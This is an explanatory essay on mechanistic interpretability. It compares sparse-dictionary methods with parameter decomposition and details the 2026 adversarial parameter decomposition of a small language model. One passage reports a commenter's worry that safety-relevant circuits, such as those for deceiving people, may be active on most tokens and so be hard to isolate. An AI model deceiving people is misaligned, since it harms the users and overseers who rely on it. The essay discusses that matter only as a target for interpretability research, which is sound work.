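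Sharkey drew a philosophical conclusion from the first solution. If mechanisms define features, then computation is more fundamental than representation. But he stressed that all the solutions were theoretical, because existing methods were not robust or scalable enough to show that any of them worked in practice. He wrote that these early ideas "certainly do not yet constitute" a third wave, which would also need experiments and a new consensus. His list of problems also included mixed results on practical tasks, for which he offered no solution.

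### Activation in place of parameter

Adam Shai, who commented on the essay, agreed with much of it but doubted that parameter decomposition was fundamentally different from what people were already doing. He took Sharkey's passage on the new foundational assumptions, replaced "Parameter Decomposition" with "Activation Decomposition", and defined mechanisms as circuits of linearly decomposed activations. The passage still made sense, with features defined by the mechanisms they activate and mechanisms, rather than features, as the fundamental units. Shai did not believe that activation decomposition was a new paradigm, so he saw no reason to think that the same words established one for parameters.

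He suspected that loose language had exaggerated the contrast. He thought that people who call features fundamental often mean something closer to representations or dictionary entries, and assume without saying so that a representation counts only if it matters to the computation. This would explain why researchers in the second wave intervene on features so often.

Sharkey replied that he had not called parameter decomposition a new paradigm, or even a new wave. He agreed that it keeps most of the second wave's ideas, and said this was because its main purpose is to solve the second wave's problems. He still thought it was different in important ways, and expected it to reduce confusion about terms such as "feature", "representation" and "circuit". Shai had also asked whether any of this should change what a typical researcher does, and Sharkey wasn't sure that it should.

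Shai's test succeeds on the passage he chose. Someone who works with sparse dictionaries can say that mechanisms are fundamental without changing her method, so the slogan doesn't separate the two approaches. The test gives a different result for Sharkey's argument about splitting, which relies on the components adding up to the weights. With "activations" in place of "weights", the argument requires dictionary entries to add up to the activations. Any accurate autoencoder meets this condition, however large its dictionary, because each input has its own activations and can use different entries to rebuild them. The real difference between the approaches is that a network has only one set of weights for all inputs, so a part that helps on one input is still there on the next, and the other parts have to allow for it.

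### Weights that several mechanisms need

Sharkey claimed another advantage for requiring the components to add up to the original weights. A sparse dictionary can miss features, but he argued that under this requirement no mechanism can be missing, and that at worst some components are not as simple as they could be or more of them are active than necessary.

A commenter on *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* was enthusiastic about the method but objected that two unrelated mechanisms might each need the full value of the same weight. If each component contains the whole weight, the components sum to twice the correct value. The commenter thought that with many such overlaps, the only valid decomposition might be a single component equal to the original network.

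Two pieces can share an entry of a matrix without causing this problem. In the small layer from the beginning, the top left weight is 2, to which piece A contributes 1.5 and piece B contributes 0.5. A alone still gives the right output on (1, 1), and B alone gives it on (1, −1), because the pieces respond to different directions in the input.

The problem does arise when two mechanisms read and write the same directions. Suppose a network doubles a number with a single weight of 2, and later layers treat the result as either a price or a distance. Both tasks need the whole weight. Giving each task's component a weight of 1 makes both answers wrong. Giving each a weight of 2 requires a third component of −2 to correct the total, which would cause errors under random masking. But a decomposition can give the doubling its own component, active for both tasks. Stochastic parameter decomposition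 did much the same with the identity matrices that every feature in its toy networks had to pass through.

Moderate sharing therefore changes the list of mechanisms but still allows a decomposition. Heavy sharing is a bigger problem. If ten mechanisms overlap in every possible combination, separating the weights by which mechanisms use them takes 1,023 pieces, and running just one mechanism requires 512 of them. A single component containing the whole network would probably give a shorter description, which is the outcome the commenter feared. How much mechanisms overlap in real networks is an empirical question that couldn't be settled in the essay.

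### A large component that nobody understands

Another commenter asked what would happen if researchers could explain many components but were left with one big component that they couldn't. Calling it insufficiently simple would not make it any less of a gap. The small layer shows how little the sum guarantees:

```
| 2  1 |     | 5  0 |     | -3  1 |
| 1  2 |  =  | 0  0 |  +  |  1  2 |
```

The first piece is easy to describe because it multiplies the first input by 5. The network does not perform this operation, even though the two pieces add up exactly to its weights. One could choose any first piece and still get the correct sum by putting the rest into the second.

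This objection refutes the claim that no mechanism can be missing, at least if a mechanism that nobody has separated from the rest counts as missing. It is a weaker objection to the method, because the sum of the components isn't the only criterion for a decomposition. The method also penalises active components. On the input (1, 1), the network needs both of these pieces but needs only A in the split into A and B, so the penalty favours that split.

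An unexplained component also differs from the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder because it is a fixed matrix, while the error is a new vector for every input. Researchers can therefore find out which inputs need the component and try to decompose it further. This makes the unexplained part of the network easier to investigate but does not shrink it. If the network needs the component on every input, and the component performs most of the computation, researchers have explained very little.

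### The redesigns of sparse dictionaries

Sharkey and his commenters argued in Kuhn's terms. Nobody seems to have published an analysis of this dispute in Lakatos's terms, so the reconstruction below is new, and neither side has endorsed it. The closest published example is *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2022), which works out a hard core and a protective belt for the use of neural networks as models of the brain. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites Lakatos on the value of predicting new facts in setting out standards for explanations in interpretability. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) treats how to choose a network's parts as one of three open problems that philosophers could help with.

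A research programme's hard core need not be stated explicitly. *String Theory and General Methodology; a Reciprocal Evaluation* (2009) identifies it with whatever the theories in a series have in common, so one can look for the core of activation-based work by checking what stayed the same across its redesigns.

The smallest fixes addressed feature strengths that the sparsity penalty had made too small. In 2024, several groups changed the penalty or how dictionary entries activate, but each autoencoder still had to reconstruct the activations at one place in the network.

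In 2024, Braun, Taylor and colleagues trained end-to-end autoencoders, whose loss instead measures how much the network's final output changes when the rebuilt activations replace the originals. This responds to the objection that autoencoders learn structure in the data that the network doesn't use. If later layers in the coloured-shapes example read only colour, an end-to-end autoencoder gains nothing by using entries for shape. If they read both, the composed dictionary with one entry per kind of object still gives the right output and still has the lower penalty. End-to-end training therefore solves the problem of unused structure better than the problem of combinations. An end-to-end autoencoder might also reach the right output by a route that the original network doesn't take.

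Transcoders learn to produce a layer's output from its input, which addresses the objection that a dictionary shows what is present but not how the network uses it. A transcoder still needs several entries to approximate a function such as x², because each entry contributes only one ReLU.

Crosscoders address duplication between layers. A crosscoder reads the activations of several layers at once and reconstructs them all from one shared list of entries, each with a separate direction in every layer. One entry can represent a feature that persists through ten layers, whereas ten separate autoencoders would each have their own version. This is one account of what it means for a representation to span layers. But the usual crosscoder reconstructs activations, as an autoencoder does, and doesn't show how one layer's features produce the next layer's.

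Cross-layer transcoders combine the last two ideas, so one entry can represent a computation whose effects persist through later layers. Anthropic researchers introduced them in March 2025. The other three redesigns date from 2024, before parameter decomposition existed, so they can't have been responses to it. Sharkey praised the research with cross-layer transcoders as real progress within the second wave, but complained that the various solutions for layers, branches and attention heads either don't fit together or leave the other problems unsolved.

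Every design still describes the network's activity as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, and the dictionary still belongs to an auxiliary network that researchers can make as large as they like. Splitting and absorption remain possible in all these designs because training rewards having fewer active entries while leaving the dictionary free to add more specific ones.

Even a clear sequence may not amount to a programme. *Methodological Reflections on the MOND/Dark Matter Debate* (2023) raises the same doubt about modified Newtonian dynamics, a family of theories that explains the motion of galaxies by changing Newton's laws instead of adding dark matter. The sequence of sparse dictionary designs does have a direction, since later designs account for more of what the network computes while keeping the same kind of part. But most of the steps responded to known faults, so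 it is hard to tell how much was planned in advance.

### Two hard cores

Several texts state or attack the assumption the redesigns kept. Sharkey traces the claim that features are the fundamental units to Olah and colleagues in 2020. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compares features to subatomic particles, which researchers can't see but have to posit to explain what they observe. It says features are generally neither neurons nor parameters. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the idea that features are directions as a commitment specific to sparse autoencoders, and they don't insist on it.

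Critics inside the field attacked this commitment before Sharkey did. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, written in a personal capacity by someone who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, questioned whether directions with specific functions are enough to describe everything a network does. It argued that this strong form of the claim was at least open to counter-evidence, and warned that people could rescue the claim by making the definition of a feature vaguer.

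The belt protects the core as Lakatos described. An earlier essay, *mech interp lacks good paradigms*, argues that researchers who look for a linear representation of a concept and fail to find one can blame the dataset or the particular model, or decide that the concept was never one of the model's features. It concludes that the linear representation hypothesis mostly explains results after the fact. The essay views superposition more favourably, crediting it with suggesting a great deal of further research, starting with how to take features out of superposition.

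Parameter decomposition had only two main versions by the end of 2025, so its core is harder to identify from its history. Both versions require the components to add up to the weights and favour using few of them on any one input. Sharkey had told Filan that decomposing the parameters was the fundamental part.

| | Activation-based decomposition | Parameter decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Hard core | Features are the basic units, and networks represent them as sparsely active directions | Mechanisms are the basic units, and they are parts that add up to the network's weights |
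| Protective belt | Dictionary size, sparsity penalty, training data, which activations to read and which to rebuild | Rank of the components, measure of which ones an input needs, weights of the loss terms, rules for grouping |
| Positive heuristic | Take features out of superposition, then use them to account for more of the computation across more layers | Recover known mechanisms in toy networks, make the method cheaper and more stable, then try networks whose mechanisms nobody knows |

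The two sides also use the word "faithful" differently. For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, an explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate activations match the model's at each layer. In parameter decomposition, faithfulness means that the components add up to the weights. The composed dictionary for the coloured shapes rebuilds the activations exactly, so it does very well by the first standard even if the network reads colour and shape separately. The arbitrary split of the small layer into a 5 and a remainder meets the second standard perfectly. Neither standard is enough to identify the parts the network uses, and a researcher who relied on only one would be assuming part of what is in dispute. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* makes the similar point that interpretability researchers in general can agree on the data and the statistics but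 disagree about what they mean, because they start from different theories.

### Two programmes or two branches of one

The two sides share fundamental assumptions. Both accept that trained networks contain an algorithm that people can understand, a conjecture that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory optimism and consider essential to the field. Both also assume that a network uses few of its parts on any one input, that it may have more parts than dimensions, and that the parts combine by addition. Both use ablation to check their results.

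Sharkey presented short description as an advantage of parameter decomposition, because most work on sparse dictionaries aims at sparsity instead. He acknowledged an exception, a 2024 method by Ayonrinde, Pearce and himself that selects autoencoders by description length. One commenter asked why description length was an attractive criterion at all. Part of the answer is that either approach can produce useless explanations without a criterion like it. *Or, partly against discussion about generic "features" in mechanistic interpretability* points out that listing what a network does on every possible input is a valid explanation of its behaviour, and that a sparse autoencoder might even favour features that memorise inputs in this way. Researchers who agree that explanations should be simple can still disagree about which is simplest. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of things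 an explanation posits from its length in bits, and note that different measures can rank explanations differently.

The people overlap as well. Sharkey helped to introduce sparse dictionaries for language models, and Braun led the work on end-to-end autoencoders a year before leading that on attribution-based parameter decomposition. The parts that the methods use have also become more alike. A transcoder entry, like a rank-one subcomponent, reads one direction and writes another, and both methods try to use few of these parts at a time. This similarity supports Shai's view, since it suggests that work on activations was moving towards mechanisms anyway.

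Many users of sparse autoencoders hold neither programme's core. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes how a constructive empiricist, who asks only that a theory fit what we can observe, would use dictionary entries to predict and control a model without claiming that they are its real concepts. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes research with a similarly practical aim. It reports that sparse autoencoders were good for suggesting unexpected hypotheses about a model, but worse than simple probes and steering vectors (directions added to the activations to change behaviour) when researchers already knew which concept they wanted. Nothing in parameter decomposition conflicts with using dictionaries in this way, so for these researchers both methods are just tools.

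People who want to know how a network computes its output probably disagree enough to make two programmes. Doerig and colleagues describe a programme's core as largely a choice of modelling language, in which researchers can state many different theories. By that fairly low standard, sums of directions and sums of weights easily count as two cores. Lakatos's own examples are claims about the world, which is a stricter standard. Shai showed that the claim that mechanisms are more fundamental than features doesn't clearly meet this standard. The claim that a network's weights divide into parts, few of which are needed at a time, comes closer, because it could be false even if sparse dictionaries kept working.

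If the mechanisms of language models turned out to overlap so heavily that every attempt to divide the weights returned nearly the whole network, researchers who decompose parameters would have to find a different way to divide the weights, accept that the network has no smaller parts, or give up the core of their programme. This would not affect researchers who use transcoders, because their dictionaries never had to add up to the weights.

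## Adversarial parameter decomposition of a language model, May 2026

By the start of 2026, nobody had decomposed a whole language model trained on ordinary text, so it was still unknown whether such a model's weights divide into parts that are mostly inactive. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) tried to decompose a small one with a third version of their method, adversarial parameter decomposition. They abbreviate it as VPD because APD already referred to the first version.

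VPD keeps the rank-one subcomponents and trained causal importances of stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD). The causal importances set how far each subcomponent can be ablated. VPD mainly adds an adversary, which searches for the most harmful ablations, and a penalty on subcomponents that the network uses often. The programme's hard core is the assumption, which Bushnaq and colleagues state openly, that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input, since otherwise it would have no separable parts to find.

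### Why unimportant parts must be removable in any combination

Suppose that on some input one part adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output by 3. A test that only removed all the unimportant parts together would class both as unimportant. VPD counts both as important, because it requires the output to stay the same no matter which of the unimportant parts are removed. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes a good subcomponent as one that can be removed "(or not!)" whenever its specific role isn't needed.

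This may seem harsh if the two parts always cancel. But a method that ignores parts that cancel can't rule out decompositions that have nothing to do with the network. For example, take a network with a single weight of 1, and write that weight as ten copies of 1 and a remainder of −9. The eleven parts add up correctly. If one copy counts as important and the other ten parts don't, running the important copy alone gives exactly the right output. Other combinations don't:

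| Masks on the nine spare copies | Mask on the remainder | Resulting weight |
|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Random | Random | 1 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.7 |
| All 0 | 1 | −8 |
| All 1 | 0 | 10 |

The ten copies are a small version of a spurious decomposition that Bushnaq and colleagues describe. It has one made-up part for each training input, which reproduces the network's output on that input and is marked as important only there. A last part, never marked as important, equals the original weights minus the sum of the others. If there are ten inputs and the network only multiplies by 1, each made-up part is a 1 and the last part is −9. The result is a lookup table of the training data, which anyone could build without looking inside the network and which would be useless on new inputs.

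The lookup table does very well on the method's other criteria. Its parts add up to the weights, each input needs only one part, and each invented part is important on only one input. A penalty on the number of parts in use would favour it over a genuine decomposition. It fails only the requirement that unimportant parts be removable in any combination, because restoring the parts for other inputs ruins the output.

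The same requirement allows researchers to combine explanations. If one set of parts explains the network's output on one input and another set explains its output on a second, running both sets together should still give roughly the right output on each. The ten copies fail this test, because two of them together make a weight of 2, which doubles every output. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to combine explanations of single inputs into explanations of narrow behaviours, and eventually of the whole network. That would be impossible if the sets interfered in this way.

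### Masks chosen to do the most damage

SPD chooses its masks at random. Random masks expose the problem in the ten-copies example, but they are much worse at detecting many small errors. The 200 small parts in the section on SPD, for example, shift an output by about 0.4 under random masks but by 10 in the worst combination. In the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, nearly 9,800 of the parts that the network uses somewhere are unimportant at a typical position in the text. If each shifted an output by the same small amount, half of them upwards and half downwards, the worst combination would shift it about 170 times as far as a typical random one.

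Random masking also practically never tests the network with all the unimportant parts removed, because the average of 9,800 random masks is almost always between 0.49 and 0.51. But a researcher who explains an output by its important parts is describing the network with only those parts left.

VPD therefore adds an adversary. Each mask is still m = g + (1 − g) × r, where g is the causal importance, but an optimiser now chooses r by gradient ascent. It calculates how the reconstruction error would change with each r, moves each r in the direction that increases the error, and clips it to between 0 and 1.

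In the ten-copies example, suppose the input is 1 and r starts at 0.5 for the nine spare copies and 0.4 for the remainder. The weight is then 1 + 4.5 − 3.6 = 1.9, and the squared error is 0.81. The gradient is 1.8 for each spare copy's r and −16.2 for the remainder's. A step of size 0.02 raises each spare copy's r to 0.54 and lowers the remainder's to 0.08, which brings the weight to 5.1. After a second step, the remainder's r is zero and the weight is 7.3. Further steps take the weight to 10.

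During training, the adversary keeps its values of r from one batch of text to the next and updates them three times per training step, because a fresh search on every batch would be slow. Since the text keeps changing, these values should come to do damage on many texts. Bushnaq and colleagues also keep the random masks, mainly to stop training from stalling early on, but also so that training also covers the average case. Both kinds of mask apply to a randomly chosen subset of the model's matrices at a time, which replaces SPD's layerwise loss and takes less compute.

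In a control run without the adversary but otherwise identical, the model's predictions were much worse when most of each unimportant part was removed, and an attack could find masks that made them worse than random guessing. In the LessWrong post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team add that the adversary seemed important for identifying which parts mattered to particular predictions, and that this casts doubt on most other methods of finding subnetworks, which use no adversary.

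Outside evidence is less favourable. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tried adding VPD's ablation loss and its loss on the sum of the weights to their own method. They found mixed or negative effects and left both losses out. Their method trains each part to reproduce the output of the matrix it comes from, so a check on the final output may be less necessary.

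### The five losses

The subcomponents of each matrix don't have to add up to it exactly, because VPD defines a remainder that makes up the difference:

```
Δ = W − (U₁V₁ + U₂V₂ + … + U_C V_C)          for each matrix W
```

The remainder can have any rank, so it could hide a complicated computation. VPD therefore fixes its causal importance at zero, lets both kinds of mask remove any amount of it, and penalises its size. The full loss is a weighted sum of five terms:

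| Loss | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Divergence from the original output under the adversary's masks | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | The same under random masks | 0.5 |
| Importance | Sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | Sum of gᵖ × log₂(1 + the subcomponent's total gᵖ over the batch) | 0.0001 |
| Remainder | Mean squared entry of Δ | 10,000,000 |

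The penalty on the remainder alone would not rule out the lookup table, because the −9 could be an ordinary subcomponent, which would leave Δ at zero. The two reconstruction losses have to rule out the table.

The exponent p falls steadily from 2 to 0.4 during training. A subcomponent with an importance of 0.1 contributes 0.01 to the importance loss at the start and 0.4 at the end, so the loss becomes closer to a count of the subcomponents in use. Starting with the low exponent would make training harder.

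Bushnaq and colleagues also found that SPD had allowed causal importances to fall slightly below zero, which made some masks negative and training unstable. SPD and APD had given different decompositions of one output matrix, and SPD had split that matrix into about 100 subcomponents instead of 50 when the penalty on importance was too high. When the team prevented negative importances, the extra splitting largely disappeared, which strengthens the case for the 50 subcomponents.

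The new method still needs tuning, mostly of the weight on the importance loss, the learning rate and the adversary's learning rate. Setting the weight on the importance loss too high makes the decomposition collapse. The SPD experiments could be judged by whether they recovered known mechanisms. For a language model, Bushnaq and colleagues mainly recommend tracking two numbers, the divergence under attack and the number of subcomponents in use at each position. Researchers can use these to identify a bad decomposition, but good scores on both don't establish that the parts are the network's own.

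### Parts that do two unrelated jobs

The frequency loss is needed because a rank-one matrix can do more than one job. For example:

```
| 1  1 |     | 1  0 |     | 0  1 |
| 0  0 |  =  | 0  0 |  +  | 0  0 |
```

The matrix on the left adds two inputs. If the inputs are never nonzero at the same time, it does two unrelated jobs, but its rank is still one. The importance loss does not favour splitting it, because the penalty for one part used at 2,000 positions is the same as for two parts used at 1,000 positions each. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in practice. Some subcomponents seemed to do one thing when the activations pointed strongly along their input direction and something unrelated when they pointed strongly the opposite way.

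The frequency loss grows slightly faster than the number of positions at which the network uses a part. If importances are 0 or 1, a part that does two jobs and is used at 2,000 positions in a batch contributes 2,000 × log₂ 2,001, or about 21,900. Two parts used at 1,000 positions each contribute about 19,900 together, so splitting the part lowers the loss. If the network always used both jobs at the same 1,000 positions, a single part would contribute about 10,000 and splitting it would double that. With the loss weights that Bushnaq and colleagues used, splitting lowers the sum of the importance and frequency losses when fewer than about a seventh of the positions that need one job also need the other.

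Their theoretical justification for the formula comes from description length. A rounding error in a part does damage on every input that uses that part, so frequently used parts have to be stored more precisely. The number of bits needed to store a part grows with the logarithm of how often the network uses it. However, they say they chose the formula largely by trial and error and aren't confident it is the best choice.

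### Grouping subcomponents into components

SPD left the grouping of subcomponents into whole mechanisms to inspection. VPD has an explicit algorithm, which looks for the grouping that minimises:

```
Σ over groups  ( positions that use the group × ( log₂ k + α × rank ) )
```

Here k is the number of groups, the rank of a group is the number of subcomponents in it, and a position uses a group if it uses any of the group's subcomponents. Attribution-based parameter decomposition derived its losses from this description length, but the algorithm here calculates it directly. It starts with each subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges two groups, choosing at random but strongly favouring the merges that shorten the description most. It continues until only one group is left, then goes back to the point where merging stopped shortening the description.

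The team rarely used the groups in their analysis and didn't tune α carefully, because they could usually interpret individual subcomponents without the groups. The algorithm counts two subcomponents as used together only if both are used at the same position in the text. In an induction head, the query subcomponent acts at the final marker and the key subcomponent at an earlier token, so the algorithm may never group them even though they belong to one mechanism.

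Grouping after training has another drawback. If the parts that add 3 and subtract 3 belong to a single mechanism spread over two matrices, the test should only consider removing them together. But the adversary acts before grouping and can remove them separately. The test is therefore stricter than necessary, and some subcomponents may count as important only for that reason. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much this matters in practice.

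*Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, an experiment report by Mayner hosted by Goodfire, gives some support to grouping subcomponents by shared use. It compared ten ways of measuring which subcomponents belong together. On 20 decompositions of toy networks, the best measure of shared use scored 0.99 at recovering the expected groups, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The gradient-based measure that Mayner had expected to do best scored about 0. Shared use also did better on the decomposed language model, where keeping only some of the groups damaged the model's predictions less. But nobody knows the correct groups for a language model, so the experiment can compare grouping methods but can't establish that any of them finds whole mechanisms.

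### The decomposed model

The target model is a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights. The team trained it on part of the Pile, a public text dataset. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million of the weights. They left out the embedding and unembedding matrices, although the SPD paper had proposed the embedding matrix as a test.

VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents. At the end of training, 9,972 were still alive, meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. The number alive per layer ranged from 848 in the second to 3,709 in the first. At each position in the text, the model used an average of 205 subcomponents, or 2.1% of those alive. This averages fewer than nine per matrix, while the rank of a matrix can be as high as 768.

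The last section ended with the possibility that mechanisms overlap so heavily that every attempt to divide the weights returns nearly the whole network. That did not happen here. The sparsity is partly a result of how heavily the losses penalise importance, so how much it means depends on how well the selected parts reproduce the model:

| Masks (remainder excluded) | Loss on new text | Pretraining compute recovered |
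|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| Every subcomponent fully on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importances used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the actual next token. A loss of 2.71 corresponds to a typical probability of 6.7%, and a loss of 2.94 to 5.3%. The last column gives the point in the original model's training at which it had the same loss. Running only the subcomponents with an importance above zero gives a model about as good as the original was after 12% of its training. Because a model improves very slowly late in training, small increases in loss correspond to large reductions in training compute. Even the 0.01 increase from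 leaving out the remainder is equivalent to removing nearly a fifth of the compute.

Bushnaq and colleagues could find only one comparable figure, 10%, for a sparse autoencoder with 16 million entries that replaced the activations at a single layer of GPT-4. VPD did about as well while decomposing every layer, though of a far smaller model. Bushnaq and colleagues note that the comparison also assumes both models used their training compute about equally efficiently, which may be false.

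Training the decomposition on runs with only the important subcomponents would easily have improved the lower rows of the table, because those runs would then have matched the original almost perfectly. But the lookup table matches perfectly too, so the better score would have proved very little. The moderate score is better evidence than a perfect one would have been, because the decomposition wasn't trained directly to achieve it.

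The result also relied on a very large importance function. SPD's toy experiments used a tiny network for each subcomponent, whereas VPD uses a single eight-layer transformer that reads the activations entering all 24 matrices. Based on its dimensions, this transformer has roughly 540 million weights, about 19 times as many as it helps to decompose. Training it took about twice as much computation as training the target model, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. Researchers can discard it afterwards, but the computation needed to train it is relevant to the LessWrong announcement's claim that parameter decomposition is more or less ready for the models people care about.

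A commenter on that announcement raised a different doubt about larger models. The method looks for parts that are needed for few tokens, but the circuits most important for safety, such as those for deceiving people, might be active much of the time. One of the authors replied that VPD can also find parts needed for nearly every token, and had done so in an attention layer. He conceded that it would have trouble separating several circuits in the same layer if all were always in use.

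### The decomposition under attack

For evaluation, the team started the adversary afresh on a batch of 128 texts and let it search for longer than it could in a single training step. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the masked model:

| Steps of attack | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
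| 320 | 40.2 |

The divergence is about 0.24 under random masks, but after 160 steps the adversary raises it to 40 by changing only parts that are supposed not to matter. That is much worse than guessing blindly, since a model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would score at most 10.8. Setting all 24 matrices to zero gives about 67. The decomposition therefore fails the requirement that every combination of these changes be harmless. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this and think better adversaries could make the decomposition much more robust.

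### How much robustness is enough

Even so, they argue that complete robustness would be undesirable. In theoretical models of computation in superposition, a layer contains more circuits than neurons, and the circuits not in use on an input each add a little interference, which mostly cancels out. An unrestricted adversary could drastically change the output by keeping the circuits that push it upwards and removing those that push it downwards. Full robustness would then require counting all of these circuits as important on every input, so the decomposition would no longer be sparse.

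The 200 small parts mentioned earlier could be an example of this harmless interference rather than a defect. On this view, damage indicates a defect only if the same masks cause it on many inputs. If the parts push in unrelated directions on different inputs, a mask that shifts the output by 10 on one input will typically shift it by only about 0.7 on another. By contrast, turning on all the spare copies in the ten-copies example ruins the output on every input. The evaluation therefore makes the adversary use the same masks for every text in the batch.

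This argument is sound, but it doesn't explain the divergence of 40.2, because that attack already had to use the same masks on all 128 texts. Either the decomposition has a systematic flaw or the masks were overfitted to that batch. Applying the same masks to new text would help distinguish these explanations. The nearest evidence comes from the adversary used in training, whose masks carry over from batch to batch and produced a divergence of only 0.57 at the end of training. That is mildly reassuring, but the decomposition had been trained against those masks, and they covered only some of the matrices at a time.

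Bushnaq and colleagues say that they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. As a practical standard, they suggest that a decomposition is robust enough if the ablations people are likely to perform, on the inputs they care about, are unlikely to be harmful. For example, someone might remove the parts a model needs for biology and expect its other abilities to survive. The masks for that edit would rarely happen to match the interference on an unrelated input, and if they did, the edited model would go wrong only on that input.

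The lookup table fails this standard because adding the parts for even a second input breaks it. To test the language model's decomposition in the same way, a researcher could take the parts that two unrelated texts need, run both sets together and compare the outputs on each text with the original model's. The researcher could then add the parts for a third text, and so on.

Nobody has set a pass mark for this standard or said in advance which ablations count as realistic, so when somebody finds a harmful combination of ablations, a defender can always reply that no one would have used it. Unless researchers fix the ablations, the inputs and the permitted error beforehand, the standard protects the programme's hard core from failure, much as Lakatos described. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether this decomposition is robust enough for explanations of single inputs to combine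 into explanations of the whole model.

### Short descriptions of weights and of computations

Even with greater robustness, describing the weights would not fully explain the computation. VPD looks for a short description of the weights the model uses on each input, but researchers want a short description of how those weights, together with the nonlinear functions between them, turn the input into the output. Bushnaq and colleagues admit that the first description is only a proxy for the second, and that they have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

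The importance and frequency losses penalize two subcomponents equally if they have the same rank and are equally common, even if one writes to a single neuron and the other to all 3,072 neurons in a layer. But a subcomponent's effect on a neuron depends on what else is written there, because the nonlinear function acts on the total. Describing the second subcomponent's effects could therefore take thousands of times as long. Splitting a subcomponent in two can also lower the frequency loss while adding a new interaction at every neuron that both halves write to.

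## Results from the May 2026 decomposition: transcoders, attention layers and a weight edit

Earlier experiments with parameter decomposition did not include transcoders, so they could not establish which approach describes a network better. Bushnaq and colleagues trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the four-layer language model they had decomposed with adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), and compared the results. They then used the decomposition to explain attention, trace two circuits and edit the model's weights.

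### Loss at equal sparsity

For the main comparison, the team replaced all four MLP layers at once with sparse reconstructions and measured how much the model's loss rose. A method does better if it needs fewer active parts for the same rise. But the methods don't share a definition of a part. A transcoder entry stands in for a piece of a whole MLP layer, a cross-layer entry writes to several layers, and a VPD subcomponent belongs to just one of an MLP layer's two weight matrices. The team therefore counted in three ways:

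- active parts per module, where a module is one transcoder or one weight matrix
- active parts per reconstructed MLP output, which counts both of a layer's matrices for VPD and allows for cross-layer entries that write from earlier layers
- the total number of weights in the active parts

The choice of count can change which method looks sparser. Suppose VPD uses ten subcomponents in each of a layer's two matrices, and a per-layer transcoder uses 20 entries. VPD is twice as sparse by the first count and equally sparse by the second. By the third, it is two and a half times less sparse, because in this model a subcomponent of an MLP matrix has 3,840 numbers and a per-layer transcoder entry has 1,536.

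VPD had the lower loss at equal sparsity on all three counts. However, the transcoders were trained in the standard way, each to reproduce its own layer's output, while VPD was trained on the model's final output, which the test measures. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that this is arguably unfair to the transcoders. VPD was also trained on about 13 billion tokens of text, compared with 500 million for each transcoder. The researchers don't say whether longer training would have helped the transcoders.

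### The same objective for both methods

The team then retrained the transcoders to match the model's final output, as VPD does. Each transcoder can take its input from the original model's activations or from the altered model's, which carry errors from earlier layers. A third option is to replace only one layer at a time. A transcoder that accurately reproduced its layer would do about equally well in all three tests.

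| Method | Rise in loss, tested as trained | Rise in loss, tested another way |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 on altered activations |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on altered activations | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 on original activations |
| Per-layer transcoders trained one layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 with all four layers replaced |
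| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

VPD loses its lead in this comparison. With original activations and 16 active entries per layer, for example, transcoders raised the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. But changing the test made the transcoders' results much worse, while barely affecting VPD's. A rise of 3 in the loss cuts the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token from 6.7% to 0.3%. Cross-layer transcoders had the same weakness.

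The likely cause is that transcoders trained together learn to correct one another's mistakes. If the first one's output is 10% too small, a later one can learn to scale it up by 11%. The final output is then right, but the later transcoder will overshoot when it is given the original activations. This hardly matters if the goal is only a sparse replacement for the model, but it is a serious fault if the goal is to find out how the model computes its output, because the model contains neither the mistake nor the correction.

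VPD avoids this partly because it trains with random subsets of its parts and matrices masked, so no part can rely on a particular pattern of errors elsewhere. Its active subcomponents are also pieces of the original weights and work with the original nonlinear functions. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute its higher loss on some tests to the fact that it doesn't compensate for errors.

One reason for caution about VPD's figures is an unexplained inconsistency. Removing the unimportant subcomponents from all 24 attention and MLP matrices raised the loss by only 0.23 in the main evaluation, yet removing them from the MLPs alone, or even from a single MLP, raised it by 0.32 or more.

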